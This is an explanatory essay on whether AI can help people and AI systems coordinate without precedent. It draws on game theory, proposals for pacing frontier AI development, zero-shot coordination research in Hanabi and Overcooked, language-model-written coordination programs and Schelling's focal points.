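# Can AI help people and machines coordinate when there is no precedent to learn from?

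## What coordination without precedent requires

Coordination means several parties choosing actions that fit together, so that each does better than if it had ignored the others. Drivers coordinate when they keep to the same side of the road, and governments do when they sign a treaty. People usually coordinate by looking at what worked before and expecting others to do the same. Most AI systems also learn from past examples, so they seem badly suited to coordination that has never happened before. Yet people hope AI will help with first-time agreements. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a proposal from a research group, suggests automated negotiation tools that could help AI companies and countries find alternatives to racing one another.

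AI companies discussing common limits on development have no precedent to learn from, because no group of developers has ever signed such an agreement. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a yardstick for common limits. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the same kind of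 figures for Anthropic's models and welcoming work on shared measures.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman want limits but do not say where the first should be set, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. There is also disagreement about what to measure. Pachocki favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan finds three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit, and notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a perplexity limit would be good but not as good as other proposals, partly because developers could game it.

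### Matching, and matching on whose terms

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple model for each part of this problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people, A and B, want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants and do not mind which. Suppose also that they cannot talk beforehand. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

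| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices where no party can gain by changing only its own. It is an equilibrium for both diners to go to Luigi's, since a diner who switched alone would eat alone. Both going to Fabio's is another, and the payoffs don't favour either one. Two perfectly logical diners who know only the payoffs can do no better than pick at random, so they miss each other half the time.

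People usually coordinate by following a convention, one of several workable options that their group has settled on. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book is the starting point for most later work, analysed a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring problem, which persists because everyone expects everyone else to keep to it. Because the problem recurs, people can follow precedent, as when diners who have met before go where they went last time.

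In a second version of the game, A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's, but both would rather eat together at either restaurant than eat alone at their favorite.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This is a mixed-motive situation, one in which the parties gain from cooperating but disagree about how, or are tempted not to. Both matches are still equilibria, but each diner now prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, each diner chooses at random, going to their own favourite restaurant two times in three. They then meet only four times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, less than the 1 that either would get by giving in.

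The second table roughly describes the developers' disagreement if yardsticks replace the restaurants. All the developers may be better off with a shared yardstick than with none, but they may rank the yardsticks differently. The comparison is only rough because the companies can talk to each other, and because agreeing on a yardstick would not ensure that they kept to it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories of the July statement think no company can slow down alone, given "intense competitive pressure". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Players are therefore tempted to break an agreement to cooperate after making it.

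### The objection from missing examples

Engineers build a learned system by showing a program many cases, called training data, and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers come close to the right ones. Because a program could do well on these cases by memorising them, engineers test it on held-out cases, which they keep out of training. Perplexity is one measure used in such tests. It is based on how much probability a model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gave equal probability to eight candidates, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed held-out dataset from its own codebase.

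IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* describes the Strategic Headwinds project, which simulates possible deals between Ukraine and Russia. The project draws on a database of 374 peace agreements, data from expert gameplay, and specialists' views on trade-offs. A simpler system could learn from the agreements alone and predict whether a given one will last. If its builders trained it on 274 agreements and tested it on the other 100, and it got 80 right, the standard error would be the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or four percentage points. They would then have a fair idea of how accurate the system would be on the next peace agreement.

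That inference holds only if the next case resembles the held-out ones. If the same system were given a pact among AI companies, the 80% would be little evidence of how well it would do. Statisticians call it distribution shift when the test cases differ in kind from the training cases. Holding back more peace agreements would shrink the four points but wouldn't reduce the shift.

The objection to using AI for unprecedented coordination builds on this. Learned systems become unreliable on cases unlike their training data, and an agreement without precedent is such a case by definition. The usual remedy is to let the system try, score the result and adjust, but a founding agreement happens only once. It may take years to succeed or fail, by which time it is too late to adjust, and nobody sees what other terms would have led to. Users also get no warning from the output, because a language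 model can draft a treaty on a subject it has no basis for judging and the draft will look as finished as any other. On this view, AI can only help people coordinate in ways they already have.

Some published work supports parts of this. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2025) lists scarce data as one of two main obstacles to predicting geopolitical events with AI, because such events are relatively rare. Even Forethought, which wants coordination tools built quickly, acknowledges that task-specific data is crucial and in some areas hard to get. It advises researchers choosing which of their own tasks to automate to pick ones that are "not rare, one-off tasks".

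*False Portents*, a Belfer Center seminar abstract by Anatoly Levshin, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, comes closest to defending the whole conclusion. Levshin argues that nobody knows how to automate abductive judgments, which are guesses at the causes that would best explain what one sees, so AI depends on people to supply them. People have good ones in physics, biology and board games, and AI can build on those. Levshin argues that people's judgments about bargaining among states are crude and sparse, and that the subject is opaque to AI for the same reasons it is opaque to people.

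Unlike the argument about examples, this one could not be answered with more data, which makes it more serious in one way. But it applies equally to people, and they do sometimes reach agreements without precedent. A tool that understood a negotiation no better than the diplomats might still help by working through more possible terms than they have time for. The premise most vulnerable to progress in AI is that nobody can automate abductive judgment, and the abstract reports no test of it.

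The objection also overstates what precedent can do. Lewis thought precedent was only one of three things that could make an option stand out to everyone, along with explicit agreement and the option's own properties. The economist Robert Sugden, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, goes further: players can learn from a record only if they already share some sense of which patterns carry over. Suppose the other player has picked the first of two options in every round so far. That record fits "always the first option" and "the first option until today, then the second" equally well. Past cases therefore never settle a coordination problem on their own, even when there are thousands of them, and the distinction between precedented and unprecedented cases is less sharp than it seems. In both, an AI helper's sense of what carries over has to match that of the people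 it works with.

### Four kinds of novelty

A case can be unprecedented because the partner, the task or the issue is new, and the objection is stronger for some of these than for others. With a new partner, a stranger joins a familiar game, as when a company joins an incident-sharing scheme whose members have followed the same rules for years. With a new task, the rules, the available moves or the payoffs have changed, even if the players have not. With a new issue, the procedure stays the same but the subject changes, as when a citizens' assembly that has dealt with a dozen questions about transport takes up one about AI.

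A new kind of agreement is harder than any of these because nobody has drawn up the options. In both restaurant tables, the diners know where they could go and what each outcome is worth to them. The AI companies have no such table. To make one, someone has to decide what to measure, who inspects and what happens after a breach, and the companies may not know what they think of an arrangement until they see it written down.

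Evidence that a program can handle one kind of novelty doesn't automatically apply to other kinds. A program that plays well with strangers may have practised the same game millions of times, so its success may not show how well it would coordinate in an unfamiliar game.

### What might stand in for examples

When there are no examples to learn from, a computer can sometimes generate them. Engineers write down the rules of a game and have a program practise in simulation, often by playing with copies of itself (self-play). Forethought mentions AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, as a case of fast automated learning of this kind. Simulation needs rules that somebody can write down and a way of scoring the result. Coordination adds another problem, as the first restaurant table shows. A program that practises with its own copies may settle on either Luigi's or Fabio's and score perfectly,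 but it will never meet a partner program that settled on the other restaurant.

General knowledge from text is another candidate. Language models learn a good deal about contracts, arms inspections and grudges by predicting all kinds of writing. A new kind of pact, such as one among AI companies, may consist mostly of familiar parts. How well a model can recombine those parts has to be tested by experiment. The obvious danger is that it will copy the most similar treaty it knows and change only the names.

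Much of what a system would otherwise infer from past cases is what the parties want. It can ask them instead, but they may not answer truthfully. Suppose a mediator asks A and B what each restaurant is worth to them, picks the one with the higher total, and tosses a coin if the totals are equal. With honest answers in the second game, both totals are 3, so A can expect 1.5. If A claims that Luigi's is worth 3, the total for Luigi's rises to 4, the mediator picks it, and A gets 2. B has the same reason to exaggerate. The mediator's procedure is a mechanism, a set of rules that turns what the parties report or do into a joint outcome. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if no party gains by misreporting what it wants, and this one is not. Honest answers can hurt a party in other ways too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission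 that publishing the perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

The last substitute for precedent is proof. Suppose both diners watch a single coin toss, with heads meaning Luigi's and tails meaning Fabio's. If B follows the rule, A gets 2 on heads and 1 on tails by following it too, and 0 by breaking it. The same reasoning applies to B, so neither gains by deviating. Each can expect ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, compared with 2/3 from choosing separately at random. This proof requires no record of earlier dinners, but it does assume that the payoffs are the ones in the table and that both diners see the coin. In a real negotiation, someone would have to check such assumptions.

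If the objection is right, none of these substitutes will do much, and an AI system will stop being useful as cases move away from its training data. An experiment would support the objection if a system helped with familiar partners or issues but left the parties no better off on held-out ones, or if it recovered only after someone gave it examples of the new kind. An experiment would count against the objection if a system left the parties better off than they would be without it, on kinds of cases missing from its training and with real counterparts who played no part in that training. A proof would also count, provided its assumptions fit the parties. The system only has to help, so raising the parties' chances from poor to middling would be enough, even if it could never have made the agreement by itself.

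A founding agreement happens only once, but researchers can still test how well a system would handle one. They can stage a hundred different first-time situations, keep each one from the system until the test, and average the results. The situations must be new to the system, so a game that a language model has already read about doesn't count. New partners, tasks and issues are fairly easy to stage in this way. A new kind of agreement is much harder, because an experimenter who lists the options beforehand has already done the new part, which is coming up with them.

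## Cooperating with strangers in games, from new partners to new tasks

Researchers have studied new partners mostly in games where all the players share one score. Nobody in such a game has a reason to cheat or hold out for better terms, so if two competent players do badly together, they have failed to coordinate. The players are programs called agents that learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on what the agent has observed so far. Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner without practicing together first.

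### Why practice with a copy falls short

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If both players pull the same lever, they get its points. Otherwise they get nothing.

In self-play, an agent and its copy eventually match on some lever, perhaps the fourth. Because matching earns points, they pull that lever more and more often until they pull no other and score 1 every time. A second agent, trained separately in the same way, is no more likely to settle on the fourth lever than on any of the other eight worth 1 point. When the two agents meet, they match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. More self-play would not help, because each agent already gets the highest possible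 score in training.

Self-play never settles on the 0.9 lever, since two copies can do better with any of the others. But it is the only lever that two strangers can both identify from the payoffs alone. The other nine differ only in labels, such as their numbers or positions, and a player can't count on a stranger to use those labels in the same way. If both players ignore labels and reason alike, each can expect 1/9 × 1 = 0.11 from pulling one of the nine at random, or 0.9 from pulling the tenth.

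Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method called other-play. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average score when the first player follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest score:

maximise J(π₁, π₂)

Other-play relabels the second player's policy and averages over all the possible relabellings:

maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every φ in Φ

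Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged, and φ is any one of them. Swapping the fourth and seventh levers is a symmetry, but swapping the fourth with the 0.9 lever is not, because they pay different amounts. If both players have learned to pull the fourth lever, a random relabelling sends the second player to each of the nine equal-paying levers equally often, and the average payoff falls to 0.11. No relabelling moves a player off the 0.9 lever, so pulling it still earns 0.9, the highest average of any policy. During training, programmers give the two copies of the agent differently relabelled versions of the game in every round. Across 30 training runs of the lever game, agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever and matched with one another.

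Hu and colleagues also proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other pair of training rules with this property yields a higher payoff. The proof assumes that labels carry no information. Other-play also can't distinguish between options with the same payoffs, so it would not help the two diners in the first restaurant game.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is a harder test. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they use a limited supply of hints to point out which of the partner's cards have a given colour or number. Together they try to build five coloured stacks in the right order, for at most 25 points. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the researchers used colour swaps as the symmetries. They trained twelve agents by each method, with different random starting points and network designs,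 and then paired the agents with one another, a test called cross-play. Agents trained by plain self-play averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Some agents were also trained to predict whether their own cards were playable. Their cross-play score was 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. All four versions scored about 24 when playing with their own copies, so self-play scores would not have shown these differences.

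Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On identical decks, the other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its success with similar agents evidently did not carry over to people.

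Most results in this field rely on cross-play, which is easy to run but usually pairs agents trained with the same software. Two companies that both adopted other-play would each write their own software. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by varying the technical details of other-play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Eleven of their 22 versions learned to play competently. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, against 4.89 for agents from the same version, a difference well within the margin of error. The result covers one game and one method, but it is reassuring about cross-play as a measure.

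*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports tests that paired agents trained by different methods in a cooking game and in a game about moving to destinations. The paper's own method held up, but agents trained by most earlier methods did much worse with these partners than with partners trained the same way. A shared training method is therefore a form of prior agreement between developers.

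Other-play also requires someone to specify a game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way for a program to learn them. In Hanabi, agents trained with 11 learned symmetries averaged 23.59 points when they played with relabelled versions of their own policies. They were trained to maximise this score, so it is weaker evidence than a score from games with strangers would be.

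### Training partners for a shared kitchen

Programs that learned Go by self-play have beaten people they had never played before. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why cooperation is different. In a contest, a program can plan for the opponent's best reply, and a worse reply only improves the program's result. In the paper's example, the program expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. When the score is shared, the same kind of mistake hurts both players. A program that aims for a joint payoff of 8, expecting the human to make the matching move, gets 1 when the human makes the other move.

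They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. The five kitchens, or layouts, pose different problems. In Coordination Ring, the cooks share a loop and collide if they go around it in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone.

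Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a program to imitate the players. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this imitation as its partner. They tested the agents first with a second imitation, built from games they had set aside, and then with 60 people recruited online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained on human data outscored the agents that had practised only with other agents, and in the other two it roughly equalled the best of them. The agents trained by self-play had learned habits that suited only a copy of themselves. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the other.

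So far this fits the objection from missing examples, since the agents needed examples of people in order to play well with people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents without those examples. Their method, fictitious co-play, begins with 32 agents that learn by self-play from different random starting points, so they can develop different habits. The researchers saved a copy of each agent before any training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. This gave them 96 partners, from untrained to expert, without extra training. A new agent then practised with these partners, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to adjust to them.

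The agent did much worse without half-trained and untrained partners in its training. Paired with an imitation of a human player, it and its partner made 10.6 deliveries per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained with finished partners alone. Paired with an untrained partner, they made 8.6 deliveries, compared with 1.0 if the agent had trained only with finished partners. Varying the training partners' network designs as well brought no improvement. In one-minute games with 114 people, the agent trained by fictitious co-play delivered more than agents trained by self-play or with a human imitation, and people preferred it as a partner. It used one pot 55.5% of the time, close to the even split that people showed, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

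For new partners, then, simulation worked better than human examples. The comparison slightly favored simulation, because Strouse and colleagues had only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data to build the imitation for testing. More human data might have narrowed the difference.

Another problem is that the partners in the pool all pursue the official score, though in different ways, and a stranger may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Partners trained for the highest score all make onion soup, so an agent that practised with them ruins the plans of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomatoes.

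### New kitchens as well as new partners

Methods like fictitious co-play usually train a separate agent for each kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on varied tasks could replace training with varied partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both, in a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play. If S(π, π′, m) is the average score when the learning agent follows policy π, its partner follows π′, and they play task m, the methods differ in whether they average S over partners, tasks or both.

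| Method | What the learning agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | average of S(π, π′, m) over partners π′, with one task m |
| Cross-environment cooperation | average of S(π, π, m) over tasks m, with a copy as partner |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | average of S(π, π′, m) over tasks m and partners π′ |

In cross-environment cooperation, an agent practises only with a copy of itself. Jha and colleagues first tested this in a game where two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach different green squares. When the squares never move, each self-play pair settles on who goes up and who goes down, and its members do badly with unfamiliar partners. An agent trained with randomly placed squares scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in a layout it had never seen, where a perfect player would have scored 0.955. A fixed plan such as "I go up" doesn't work when the squares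 keep moving, which may be why these agents learned something more general.

Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates Overcooked kitchens at random from about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ possibilities. They compared agents trained across many kitchens with agents trained in a single kitchen using either fictitious co-play or E3T. E3T, then the leading method for a single kitchen, adds randomness to the practice partner and trains the agent to predict what others will do. Every method got 3 billion steps of training. In 100 new kitchens, the agents trained across kitchens did well with strangers, while those from fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero. Jha and colleagues suggest that the single-kitchen agents had learned sequences such as going to the third cell from the left, which are useless when the pot is somewhere else. When the agents trained across kitchens got extra practice in one kitchen,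 their scores rose there but fell in new kitchens.

Eighty people played with the agents in one of two kitchens that only the rival agents had trained in. The cross-environment agents outscored fictitious co-play but fell short of E3T. But they bumped into people less often than any other agent did, and people rated them as better partners. An agent that adapts to people may lose points when those people play badly, so it can score lower and still be rated higher.

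Training on varied tasks does not ensure that an agent can cooperate with new partners, as a foraging game in the work of Zhang and colleagues shows. Two agents on a grid earn a reward only when both reach and stay on the same one of two goals. The researchers tested each method with familiar and new goal positions, and with familiar and new partners. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals were in new positions. Cross-environment cooperation handled new positions well, but when the partners were also new, it scored about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play. An agent can have seen every possible arrangement of the goals and still choose between them by a habit that a new partner may not share.

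Cross-Environment Co-Play deals with such habits by giving the agent partners who have different ones. Zhang and colleagues first trained several agents by self-play across random tasks and saved early, middle and late versions of six of them. A new agent then practised with these partners, again across random tasks. It also learned to predict the next state of the game, which it could not do well without anticipating its partner's move. Learning to predict seems to matter, because scores with strangers fell when Zhang and colleagues removed it, and Jha and colleagues had earlier combined varied partners with varied kitchens without good results.

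In Overcooked, the new method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, had the best average cross-play score in the five original kitchens, although it had never trained in them and most of the other methods had. In 100 more held-out kitchens, the methods trained on a single kitchen failed, and Co-Play outscored cross-environment cooperation. In a study with 73 people, each person played one game with each of six kinds of agent, in one of two original kitchens. People scored significantly higher with Co-Play agents than with any of the other five kinds, and rated Co-Play agents as more adaptable and less frustrating.

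The six did not include E3T, which had outperformed cross-environment cooperation when playing with people, so the study does not show which method is best. It is still stronger evidence against the objection than fictitious co-play was, because the agent had not encountered the people or the kitchen in training.

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar positions

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) questioned what the scores in these kitchens measure. Two agents may fail together because their conventions clash, as with the levers. They may also fail because one does something harmless but unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, and the other has never learned what to do in that situation.

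A small game separates the two causes. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always work out the animal without any prior agreement. Self-play agents still failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice lit. A Bob that had practised with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

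To look for the same effect in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play and changed where their practice games began. They repeatedly let the agents play one another, saved every tenth position, and started later practice games from saved positions chosen at random. The agents saw more of the game this way, but each still trained only with its own copy, so they had no chance to develop shared conventions. The gap in the table is the difference between an agent's score with its copy and its score with strangers.

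| Kitchen | Score with strangers, ordinary self-play | Score with strangers, varied starts | Gap, ordinary self-play | Gap, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

Two of the kitchens had almost no gap even with ordinary self-play. In the other three, the combined gap fell from 283 points with ordinary self-play to 123 with varied starts, so unfamiliar positions explain more than half of it. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination. The evidence for this is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap nearly vanished. In Coordination Ring, 71 of the 118 points remained. The cooks there can circle in either direction, so some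 of the remaining gap probably comes from conflicting conventions, though the saved positions may also have left out some that mattered.

This changes how to read the older results. Untrained partners in fictitious co-play act clumsily and put the learning agent in many unusual situations, which may be why deliveries fell by more than half when the less skilled partners were left out. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their own result, that the human imitation might have helped because it was erratic rather than because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but they also suggested that an agent trained on arbitrary kitchens might do much better with people even without human data, which is close to what Jha and colleagues later found.

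Much of the progress in Overcooked may therefore come from agents coping better with surprises. The agents did become better partners for people, but this improvement is weaker evidence that an agent can settle with a stranger on one of several workable plans.

Conventions matter somewhat even in the older Overcooked kitchens. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people playing the game follow varied conventions. Its agents, which had learned several conventions, were the only ones in the study to beat 3.25, the average score people reached with an expert human partner. Zhang and colleagues also found that their own practice partners differed in which way they went around the Coordination Ring layout.

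### When only one cook knows the recipe

Gessler and colleagues built a new version of the game, also called OvercookedV2, in which seeing every position would not be enough. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and in the new layouts only one of the two can see which recipe to make.

In the "grounded coordination" kitchens, one cook knows the recipe and can take a penalty to press a button that reveals it to the other. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing signals that a stranger wouldn't understand, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the counter. The "test-time protocol" kitchens have no button, so the cooks have to work out a code as they play, using feedback on whether each delivery was correct. In the "demo cook" kitchens, the other cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that the informed cook puts in the pot.

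*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares the older methods with programs written by language models. The table shows average scores for players paired with strangers made by the same method. A negative score means penalties outweighed correct deliveries.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 |
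|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 196 |
| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 203 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 | 130 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 172 |
| Test-time protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 218 |

Training from varied starts helped agents play with strangers a good deal in one of these kitchens, but left the score below zero in four. The same agents scored between 137 and 192 with copies of themselves, so they could cook but lacked a way to tell a stranger what to cook. Other-play and fictitious co-play did little better, and Gessler and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the field needed fundamentally new methods that could adapt during play.

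General-purpose language models have since solved most of the problem. Chirra and colleagues gave each model the rules of the game, tools for writing and running code, and the goal of coordinating with partners that someone else had generated. The model wrote a policy as a computer program, ran it alongside a copy of itself, studied the results and revised it. It had no access to programs from other runs, the simulator's source code or the internet. All four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, beat every older method in every kitchen. Programs from different model families also worked together, and the approach also worked in newly designed kitchens.

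The feedback came only from self-play, the same kind of practice that goes wrong with the levers. However, the models were told that they would play with strangers, and they used general knowledge learned from text. Their programs took on complementary roles, modelled how a partner would respond, and formed conventions during play.

The models may have read about these kitchens in training. When Chirra and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to name the six layouts, it got none right, yet its programs outscored all the older methods. This makes it less likely that the model had memorised solutions, but it could still have been familiar with Overcooked more generally, since people have written about the game for years.

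The same approach worked in Yokai. In a version where players have to remember cards, other-play scored 0, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 with one another. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in a small sample of 25 games. In Hanabi, the researchers gave the models a written list of conventions that human players use. The resulting programs did better than earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions, but worse than the strongest methods when paired with one another. The Hanabi programs were following a written precedent, which is useful but easier than coordinating without one.

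Language models do much worse in some simpler tests. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly older models on nine very small games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal by switching on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Since the players have no agreed meaning for the light, the best choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog", and each justified its choice as the usual or natural one. Pairs of different models scored well below 5.

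Hayler and colleagues then added a general instruction to avoid actions that rely on arbitrary conventions, and the models consistently removed the wall. The instruction is roughly other-play written in English. It lowered the failure rate in six of the nine games for one model and in five for another. In games where the players had to develop a code during play, the instruction made the models too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

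Differences in method help reconcile the two sets of results. Hayler and colleagues had their models choose moves directly or write a program in one attempt, whereas Chirra and colleagues let newer models test and revise their programs. Using a newer model is not enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did, yet its revised programs beat all the older methods in OvercookedV2. Combining practice in simulation with general knowledge from text seems to work better than using either alone.

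### How new the new tasks are

All these games give both players the same payoff, unlike the board game Diplomacy or the Concordia Contest for language agents, where interests partly conflict. The tasks also vary less than one might expect from the number of kitchens. Jha and colleagues' generator takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, places the pots, onions, plates and delivery points at random, ensures that the cooks can reach what they need, and sometimes rotates the result. Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure. Both studies drew their 100 test kitchens from the generator that produced their training kitchens. The human participants played in two of the five original kitchens, whose walls the generator had used.

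In the formulas above, the task m determines only how a game starts. The available moves, their effects and the reward for a delivery are the same in all 10¹⁷ kitchens. If a new task means new rules, moves or payoffs, a rearranged kitchen is only slightly new. As with the held-out peace agreements, the score on held-out kitchens is a fair guide to performance in other kitchens from the same generator, but a poor guide to performance in a kitchen where the cooks also have to wash the dishes.

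Programs written by language models depend less on a generator, because the model can start from a written description of a game. But someone still has to supply the rules and scoring. Zhang and colleagues propose training on a wider range of environments, which would help with the features that designers thought to vary. Designers would have to list the possible terms of a pact among AI companies before writing a generator of such pacts, and nobody has done so yet.

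## Choosing the same option without communicating

Other-play makes an agent ignore labels because a stranger may read them differently, but people use labels to coordinate. When the payoffs favour no option, they look for a name, position or association that the other person is likely to notice too, and they choose the same option far more often than they would by chance. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used the term "focal point" for an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out to all of them.

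### Schelling's puzzles

Suppose a couple lose each other in a department store and have no plan for where to meet. The husband can't simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious. Schelling tried puzzles like this on an admittedly unscientific sample of about forty people, who could win by matching the answer of a partner or of the rest of the group.

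| Puzzle | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads (36 of 42 people) |
| Tick one square in a grid of sixteen | Upper left (24 of 41) |
| Write any positive number | 1 (two-fifths) |
| Divide $100 into two piles as your partner does | $50 and $50 (36 of 41) |
| Meet someone in New York, with no place agreed | Grand Central Station (a majority) |
| Choose the time for that meeting | Noon (nearly everyone) |

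Every matching pair of answers is an equilibrium, so the grid has sixteen equally good equilibria, and standard theory does not predict which one the players will reach. Two people who ticked squares at random would match one time in sixteen. Unlike in the lever game, where the payoffs singled out one lever, the payoffs here are the same for every match.

Schelling thought that choosing the same option might depend "on imagination more than on logic". Precedent was one possible clue, but so were analogy, symmetry, accidental arrangement and what the parties knew about each other. Logic helps mainly by identifying unique options. One of his maps showed a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who went to the house all met, while the other four each chose a different crossroads.

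Which option stands out also depends on who is choosing. In *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview with Aaron Steelman, Schelling explained the Grand Central answer. Many of his respondents were Yale students in the 1950s, when most men and women in New England attended separate colleges. Couples met in New York, where the trains all came into Grand Central. When he asked later students the same question, they "almost never" gave that answer. The earlier respondents had no precedent for this particular meeting, but they could rely on their common background.

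Focal points can also settle mixed-motive situations. In another of Schelling's puzzles, which has the same structure as the second restaurant game, A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both say heads, and the reverse if both say tails. Schelling found that the party who did worse at the focal point quite often accepted it, knowing that the other expected this. The result need not be fair. If two parachutists must meet and the only obvious place is a bridge, the one who landed farther away has to walk more. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) treat such conflicts of interest as the harder case, since labels work very well as cues when interests coincide. Parties who disagree about what split is fair may also see different focal points.

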